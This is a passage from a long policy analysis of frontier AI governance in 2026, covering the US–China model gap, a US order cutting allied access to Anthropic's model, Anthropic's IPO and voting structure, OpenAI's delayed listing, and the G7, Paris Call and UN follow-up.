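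K3 had caught up in some kinds of work but not others. It came first in a ranking, based on people's preferences, of code for the visible parts of websites and apps. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

The best evidence on K3 for the security problems that concern Rossi is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British and American government testers found the model "significantly below" the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, which does not fit well with a gap of a couple of weeks.

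Other cyber tests still suggest that the gap has narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the best models released five months before it, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind. In the institute's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged by six to ten months. Estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag were therefore eight, five or two months, depending on who chose the tasks.

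The gap between American and Chinese models has varied over time. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its four-month estimate to a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. By late November some expected the gap to widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation, or training on another model's replies.

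Percentages make the gap look smaller. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". It put the difference at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3% in October. But the significance of a few points can vary greatly between tests, and neither figure shows how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up.

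The size of the gap also depends on American decisions. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own computers, staff and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They wanted to know whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down, but the distinction also matters for Rossi's argument. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, stricter limits on access to American models would lengthen the American lead. The same limits could also make it harder for allies to use those models unless Washington distinguished allied customers from Chinese ones, which the June order did not attempt to do.

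### Fried on governments and companies

*Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried's essay for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, covers many of the same events but describes them as a contest between governments and companies. Fried thinks the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over who had the final say, and that most commentators misread their dispute as an argument about ethics.

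Fried gives three reasons why a company should not have it. First, terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and democracies normally leave their interpretation to legislatures, courts and military authorities. Second, if every supplier wrote its own restrictions, an operation could comply with one company's policy and break another's. Third, once AI becomes essential infrastructure, a company that can suspend its service has something close to a veto over the state. A military will therefore see a supplier that reserves this right as a weakness, however good the supplier's intentions.

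Fried cites *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 letter on AI, to show that the question goes beyond contracts. In it, the Pope rejected the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". At the letter's presentation in the Vatican, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah argued that developers could not set the ethical limits of their systems alone, because commercial incentives influenced developers. That is an unusual admission from inside the industry, though Altman came close to it at Évian when he asked leaders to keep their responsibilities.

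The essay then discusses the June order, in which it was a government that cut off access. An advisory council to the French government called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning that Europe's long-standing fear of a remote shutdown had come true. Fried concludes that the United States, the companies and Europe now agree that frontier models are strategically important, but want different things. The United States treats the models as a national security asset, the companies want to keep some say over who uses them, and Europe wants to depend less on both.

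Fried overstates how much formal control Washington had acquired. According to the essay, Trump's order of 2 June requires companies to give the government access to new models before release, but the order made such access voluntary. OpenAI was therefore under no legal obligation when it gave way to a request to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model.

Fried's examples also make the contest look one-sided. Fried describes AI companies as "increasingly at the mercy of" particular countries' laws and politics, and expects access to frontier models to become a geopolitical privilege. This is much closer to Rossi's view than the talk of rival powers suggests. Both writers start with private companies and conclude that the greatest danger to the allies is what Washington can make those companies do.

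The Pentagon's reasoning, as Fried presents it, applies just as well to the allies. If an army cannot safely rely on a supplier that might suspend service in a crisis, the German army cannot safely rely on an American supplier whose government might order a suspension, because it makes little difference to the Germans whether the company or the US government makes the decision.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has warned Europeans against drawing this conclusion too quickly. He told the French journal Le Grand Continent that countries which reject foreign suppliers for political reasons may end up with weaker armed forces and only the appearance of sovereignty. Karp's company sells software to those armed forces, but an ally that refuses American models does have to accept something worse or build its own.

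### How concentrated the industry is

IANS summarises Rossi's premise as AI being "concentrated in the hands of private companies". The evidence for this is strong for computing power. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total computing power in the study was in the United States and 15% in China, the same shares that the UN's scientific panel on AI reports for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The study's data covered only a small part of the world's total, so its percentages are rough.

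The companies that develop the models often do not own the machines that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied heavily on other companies' data centres. An allied government may therefore depend on one American company's model running on another American company's computers, and the US government can give orders to both.

The evidence on the models themselves is more mixed. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thought it was too early to say how competition in generative AI would develop. Several companies were competing to develop models, but the OECD saw risks in their links to larger technology companies and in newcomers' difficulty getting good data and computing power. Private investment is concentrated in the United States, which attracted about 23 times as much as China by Stanford's count.

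Since then China has added many competitors. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Fried quotes a study from the Center for a New American Security that counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Prices also suggest real competition. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, though it was up to 41% more expensive on the others.

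So Rossi's premise is true of the best models and less true of models a few months behind them. Governments that need the strongest cyber abilities have only a handful of possible suppliers, nearly all of them American, but they have many for office work or translation. Most of the additional suppliers are Chinese, and a Western defence ministry will be reluctant to use them for anything sensitive.

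### Private ownership or American jurisdiction

Changing one fact at a time can test the two explanations of the allies' problem, private ownership and American jurisdiction. If the US government had owned Anthropic in June 2026, foreigners would still have lost access to Fable 5, and no company would have had a commercial reason to argue for restoring it. If Anthropic had been a private company based in Paris, Lutnick's letter would have been much harder to enforce, although Washington could still have put pressure on its supply of American chips. On this evidence, American jurisdiction was the main problem, though the Starlink episode in Ukraine suggests that private ownership also carries a risk.

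The allies have been subject to American export rules for decades. The United States can, for example, withhold parts and upgrades for the fighter jets it sells them, but an air force can keep flying the jets it already has for a while. Customers lost Fable 5 the same night because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. According to Al Majalla, Macron's government thought that keeping such models from allies was dangerous in itself, because the allies needed the models to protect energy, water and health networks.

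Governments that blame private ownership would want stronger contracts. They could copy the American memorandum of 5 June and forbid a supplier to disable a system their forces rely on. They could also buy from several companies, so that none of them had a veto. These measures would help against a repeat of the Starlink case. They would not have helped in June, because an American export order binds every American supplier, however many a government buys from and whatever their contracts say.

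If jurisdiction is the problem, allies have to either get a promise from Washington or reduce what it can take away. The trusted partners arrangement was an attempt to get that promise. Its value would depend on how hard it was to withdraw, and Lutnick's partial return of Mythos 5 in June had been easy to revoke.

A country can reduce its exposure by running open-weight models on its own computers, since nobody can switch off a copy it has already downloaded. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. That is a reasonable first estimate of how far behind a country would be if it relied on open-weight models. The delay would matter little for many public services, but it would matter more in cyber defence, where a defender with an older model may face an attacker with a newer one. Many of the strongest open-weight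 models are Chinese. A downloaded copy need not send any data to China, but it could have weaknesses that are hard to find.

Building a frontier model together would deal with both problems, at much greater expense. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford University paper, argues that states without their own frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. The supplier's country can exploit states that adopt American or Chinese systems by restricting service or holding back the best abilities, and states that avoid those systems fall behind. The paper proposes joint development. The partners would still need advanced chips and a great deal of computing power, and on the UN panel's figures all the countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the computing power that the largest machines provide.

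Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more modest recommendation that middle powers have enough capacity of their own to keep a choice. They cannot match the United States or China in every part of the technology, and the paper advises them against seeking self-sufficiency or breaking off useful partnerships. Enough capacity might mean being able to run essential services on a weaker model for some months, which is considerably cheaper than competing with OpenAI.

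*AI preparedness*, a set of proposals for Europe from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a high-security data centre under European control and more investment in the continent's strengths in semiconductors. The second proposal could give Europe bargaining power. American AI companies depend on Europe too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This would be of little use against a company that refused a contract, but it might make a US government more hesitant to cut off its allies again. The US government also has leverage over ASML, because the company's machines contain American parts, and the Dutch government has already restricted sales to China under American pressure.

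## The stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic

When Altman and Amodei met the G7 leaders, both were preparing to take their companies public. Listing would raise a great deal of money, which could make the companies more powerful, but it would also put them under American securities law, which could make them easier to control.

### What the companies had filed by June

In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares on a stock exchange for the first time. Until then, its shares belong to founders, staff and private investors, and it can keep most of its finances secret. To sell shares to the American public, it has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The main registration document, Form S-1, covers the company's accounts, its risks and the rules on who controls it.

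A company can first submit the S-1 as a confidential draft. SEC staff send back questions, and the company revises the text in private. It must publish the document at least 15 days before the "road show", when executives pitch the shares to large investors. A company that drops its plans before then does not have to publish it.

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft filing for a stock market listing (Michigan Public, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, 2026). OpenAI also filed in June, according to Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). A reader's comment beneath that essay gives the date as 8 June. If that is right, both companies had filed before the summit, but their accounts were not public when the leaders met their executives.

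Private investors had already put $65 billion into Anthropic in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion, according to techyes' *Anthropic has officially filed to go public* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would probably have published its S-1 by the time Anthropic set a share price, allowing investors to compare the two companies, but this did not happen.

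Macron warned at Évian that orders like the one in June could reduce the companies' value. The timing made his warning somewhat more credible, because the June order came less than two weeks after Anthropic's filing.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. He calculated that the company had about $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Those commitments largely explain why it wanted more cash.

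Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Several of them supply Anthropic, so some of their money will come back to them as payment for chips and computing.

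AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called Anthropic's IPO the largest on record. The previous record holder was Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June.

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, but had lost over half of that gain by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

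On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

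The S-1 partly supports their complaint. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. But the statement does not seem to have put off many buyers. The banks running the sale used their full option on 147 million extra shares.

### OpenAI waits

By late June OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina (*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). In September the company ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

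Both reasons may be genuine, but OpenAI's private fundraising suggests that money mattered. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December, according to the same article, it had reduced this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected, and had moved the IPO to the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised so far at about $11 billion. So in early December people could buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange but not OpenAI's.

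The delay has left outsiders guessing about OpenAI's finances. In September news organisations widely reported that its annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was $20 billion too high. According to its sources, the $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $30 on to the developer, the developer can report either $100 or $30 as revenue. Both methods can be legitimate, but they make companies look very different in size.

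OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, compared with Anthropic's $16.8 billion, though the companies' different accounting methods probably explain part of the gap.

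### Why a valuation is not a GDP

Anthropic's value in early December was close to Canada's yearly GDP of roughly $2.3 trillion. GDP measures what a country produces in one year, while a valuation is the price today of owning a company and all its future profit. The similar figures therefore don't mean that Anthropic had become as large as a G7 economy.

A simple formula shows the gap between a company valued at $2.2 trillion and Canada's economy. If a company will make a profit of P next year, its profits will grow at a rate g forever, and investors want a yearly return of r, then its shares should be worth P/(r − g). With r at 8% and g at 4%, a valuation of $2.2 trillion requires a profit of only $88 billion next year. On the same terms, all of Canada's future output would be worth more than $57 trillion.

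Comparing annual revenue with annual GDP is fairer. At the rate of its third quarter, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, or 3% of Canada's GDP. Even this overstates Anthropic's relative size, because GDP leaves out what a business buys from other businesses, and Anthropic buys a great deal of computing power.

Valuations also change much faster than economies. Anthropic's valuation rose by nearly $900 billion between its low in late November and 3 December, although the company itself can hardly have changed much in a week.

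Government revenue is a better measure of power than GDP because a government can decide how to spend it. Canada's federal government took in about C$510 billion (some US$365 billion) in the financial year that ended in March 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about a seventh of that, and the federal figure excludes the large sums that Canada's provinces collect. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Canada's federal deficit was about 7% of revenue. Unlike Canada, which can raise taxes, OpenAI depends on customers who can leave.

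### Who holds the votes

Buying a share in Anthropic gives the public almost no say in how the company is run. The company has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, set out from the S-1:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
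| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's co-founders win nearly every ordinary vote if most of them agree. If they cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and outside shareholders might decide the outcome only in that case. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

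The trust is supposed to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October, four of the five seats were filled, with trustees including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust was to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

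Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders hold their special share through a company, and the share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. He expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, the seven founders mostly control Anthropic.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the business. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025 after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Those conditions give two elected officials influence over OpenAI that has no obvious counterpart at Anthropic. OpenAI could still change who holds its votes before it lists.

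Arrangements like these have a poor record. In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's ended in a long fight with its owner, Unilever. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a comparable fight in public.

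Fan and Nguyen, writing about the governance of AI start-ups, want corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee. That would at least make one safeguard a legal duty rather than the founders' choice.

### Disclosure and lawsuits

Shareholders' rights to information and to sue are much stronger than their voting rights. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and report certain major events within days, almost certainly including a government order that shut down its main product. Anthropic chose to announce the June order, but a listed company would find it hard to hide such an order, or the promises it made to get the order lifted, from its investors.

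If an S-1 contains a serious falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they checked carefully. Shareholders can also sue over false statements made later, but then they have to prove intent or recklessness. So Anthropic now has a financial reason to be accurate about how well its safeguards work.

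The same rules can encourage companies to list every danger in general terms, because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue. Anthropic's S-1 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted, but Mowshowitz thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He considered much of the document boilerplate.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its declared purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states this on its cover. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. At the IPO price, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $30 billion,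 so the listing made such a lawsuit possible for far more people. They would still probably lose most cases, because the courts give directors wide discretion over how to weigh these interests.

Going public does increase outside scrutiny of both companies. But securities law protects investors, so a Canadian hospital that lost access to Fable 5 would have no claim under it. Neither the SEC nor a shareholder can decide which models Anthropic may release or which countries may use them.

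### Concentrated money and political influence

In a July 2026 essay for the Guardian, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They think protests against data centres distract from the companies' real aim, which is to capture the value that whole industries create.

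Schneier and Sanders argue that the companies turn money into political influence and use it to shape the rules that apply to them. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on opposite sides of the New York primary that Mukunda also discussed. Schneier and Sanders regard the two companies' dispute over AI safety as mostly marketing, since both gain when voters believe that their products are immensely powerful. They also describe how developers of a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle sued a Michigan township of 3,000 people that had voted against it, and forced a settlement that let construction go ahead.

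The investment figures support their premise. Venture capital is money that investors put into private companies they expect to grow. The accounting firm KPMG counted a record $330.9 billion of it worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, of which OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30.6 billion (KPMG, 2026). Five American companies took 57% of the total. In the second quarter, Anthropic raised $65 billion, more than a quarter of the $227.4 billion total (KPMG, 2026). Over the half-year, the two companies received about 39% of all venture capital worldwide. The total fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, though the largest deals were still mostly in AI (KPMG, 2026).

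It is less clear that the money gets the companies the rules they want. In New York, a supporter of AI safety rules won despite it. Schneier and Sanders may also be too quick to treat the rivalry between the two companies as staged. If one company wants strict federal rules and the other wants light ones, lawmakers have a real choice, even if both companies expect to profit.

Anthropic's IPO is also unlikely to matter much through campaign spending. The roughly $29 million that AI billionaires spent on the New York race is about 0.03% of what the company raised in November. Both companies could already afford as much political spending as they wanted, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft AI bill in Congress before it went public.

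The IPO may matter more because of who owns the shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, which would be nearly $19 billion at the offer price. The company will also join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, and funds that track the index will then have to buy the stock. Many savers will lose money if a regulator restricts Anthropic's models. Because those savers can vote in elections, politicians may become more reluctant to repeat the June order, even though the savers cannot outvote the founders at a shareholders' meeting.

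Schneier and Sanders returned to the subject in August, when technology shares were falling, and suggested that markets might decide OpenAI and Anthropic would never be profitable enough. They argued that the US government should then take over both companies, run their research as national laboratories and manage their computing power like a public utility. Investors have since paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares, so that outcome looks unlikely for now, although OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. Schneier and Sanders, both sharp critics of the industry, still take it for granted that the government could absorb both companies if it chose to.

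## What governments and companies did from July to December 2026

By early December 2026, the standards forum that Altman and Hassabis had asked for at Évian did not exist, and no government appears to have published a membership list or conditions for the trusted partners arrangement. G7 ministers met to follow up on the summit, but a month later than Macron had planned and only by video.

### The G7 ministers' meeting

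Macron had wanted ministers and several leaders to finish planning a common platform in September. But DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) described his promise as work that would begin "in the coming months", so other governments may never have treated September as a deadline.

The closest thing to the promised meeting that month came on 22 September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before companies released them. Carney had said the week before that a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense, a comparison he had reportedly also made at Évian. His government was now promoting the idea openly.

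The French minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the formal meeting online on 20 October. All seven members and the EU took part, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The OECD was the only outside participant in the discussion of AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for a second item, on protecting young people online. The report lists no companies or heads of government.

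France published the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's account of a discussion and usually means the members did not negotiate a joint text. The ministers discussed how developers could reduce risks at every stage, including before release. They were worried about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models behaving in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of control. The statement called on G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

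The statement recommended using existing bodies for this work, such as the international standards organisations, an OECD working group and a network of government testing institutes, and France did not announce a new one. The statement also listed the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders had left out of their texts in June. By October, 31 organisations had published answers under the revised framework, up from 19 in the first round in April 2025.

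The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group to connect the four G7 channels that already deal with parts of the problem: digital policy, cybersecurity, financial regulation and foreign affairs. They did not decide to create one. 春夏冬 thinks relying on existing bodies suits Japan, because a new institution would have started a contest over who would design and lead it. It probably suited the United States too. Seven weeks earlier, a White House official had said that Washington would press other countries not to set up new organisations to oversee AI.

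### The Paris declaration

Macron then brought together a larger group that included the companies. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers met on 9 November, in Paris and by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the discussion, as did Bessent, the US treasury secretary. Heads of government and chief executives both signed the resulting declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

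The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and invited further endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omitted Sakana AI, perhaps by mistake, and added "verification" to the areas where the signatories wanted quick results.

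By 10 November, the G7 governments and the companies that had attended the Évian lunch had divided as follows:

| G7 member | Did its government sign? | Did its companies from the lunch sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Cohere did |
| France | Yes | Mistral AI did |
| Germany | No | Black Forest Labs did |
| Italy | No | Domyn did |
| Japan | Yes | Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Synthesia did |
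| United States | No | OpenAI and Anthropic did; Google, Meta and Salesforce did not |

The US government had declined to join the commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic made to foreign governments. The two companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down any model they run themselves, including those still in training. They also promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and for both companies the most important such authority is in Washington.

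The governments instead promised to give whistleblowers safe ways to report concerns, and accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. They also promised to work with researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that were not sensitive.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. This criticism seems right, since the declaration includes no penalties and names no body to check whether signatories keep their promises. On sharing news of serious incidents, the signatories agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

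The format supports the parity claim more than the seating at Évian did, because chief executives and heads of government signed the same text. But the format wasn't new either. In 2018 Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace. Dozens of states and hundreds of companies supported it, including Microsoft and Google, but few people concluded from it that Microsoft had become the equal of a state.

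Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone. That was an exaggeration. Bessent had taken part, but neither the United States nor China had signed the declaration. Signing was voluntary, and the declaration could not affect those who refused.

The declaration does not create the standards forum. The signatories promised "a structured framework for cooperation", but did not give it a secretariat or a start date. Canada and Britain also renewed their own partnership on AI security on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

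### What happened to trusted partners

The trusted partner idea seemed to advance in the weeks after Évian. Macron expected progress within weeks on access to the leading American models, and there were reports of an American-led coalition with a trusted partner programme, according to Bitter. Diplomatic sources had described the idea to The National as a way for allies to exchange innovations while keeping China from catching up. Then Lutnick lifted the June order and foreign customers regained access to Fable 5, which probably made an agreement less urgent.

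In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies and other organisations would get access to the newest AI models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had previously made that choice through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar group called Daybreak. The order of 2 June had called for developers and the government to choose together. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approved releases by private companies.

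By early August, the White House had finished the framework for reviewing new models but had no plans to publish it, and it was still unpublished in October. The process was supposed to be voluntary and reportedly exempted American open-weight models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). In *The Many Open Questions*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing and asked whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

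If the framework forbids giving trusted partners early access to new models, Anthropic could not give the German government that access even if both wanted it. While the text is secret, Germany cannot easily know what it would have to ask Washington to change.

The United States did build a supply-chain partnership with its allies over the same months. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025, covers semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were among ten new partners that joined at a summit in Washington in late June, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the department started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. The department had planned to begin with a pilot at Panama's ports,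 using a system that verifies where shipments come from. Faster chip deliveries would help an ally build data centres but would not guarantee it access to a frontier model.

In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also closed a gap in its chip controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop restricted customers from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. ("Super intelligence" had by then become the Trump administration's usual term for AI.) The rule covers chips and servers, not models. The United States issued it alone, although it affects data centres in countries that had no vote on it.

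Washington does not seem to have given the allies the guaranteed access that they and the executives wanted. In early December, as on 11 June, foreign customers could use the leading public models because no American order stopped them.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

On 2 July, two weeks after the lunch, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who runs the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and several executives.

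The national leaders include those of Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The executives include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere. Tanner and colleagues name no leader of a G7 country and nobody from OpenAI, but their list is incomplete.

They see the commission as a sign that company chiefs now have an institutional place among leaders. That is true in a literal sense, because an executive on the commission has the same title as a president. But the commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, a UN body that publishes reports and sets targets for internet access. The new commission's first priority is similar, to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Governments and companies can ignore such a body's advice, so equal membership gives the executives very little power. It may give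 them better access to leaders whose countries are about to buy AI systems.

### The United Nations and China

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created by the UN General Assembly, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also attended, but the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting.

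In the preparations for the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked help building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking fits what India and the poorer countries had been asking for. The United States sent a White House adviser instead of a senior official. It had little reason to send anyone higher-ranking, because no rules were being negotiated. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

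China got further than the democracies, which were still discussing whether to start an international AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably also be in Shanghai.

At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, a Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models. Altman had asked the G7 leaders for global testing standards, and China was now offering its own way to develop them.

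At the Pax Silica summit in June, before China's agreement, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement in favour of AI for economic growth. Slightly more countries signed it than signed China's agreement, but supporting a statement commits a government to much less than founding an organisation. Only governments signed the two documents, and no company had a vote on either.

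### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that could do most to restrain AI, dealt with each other directly. After their September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

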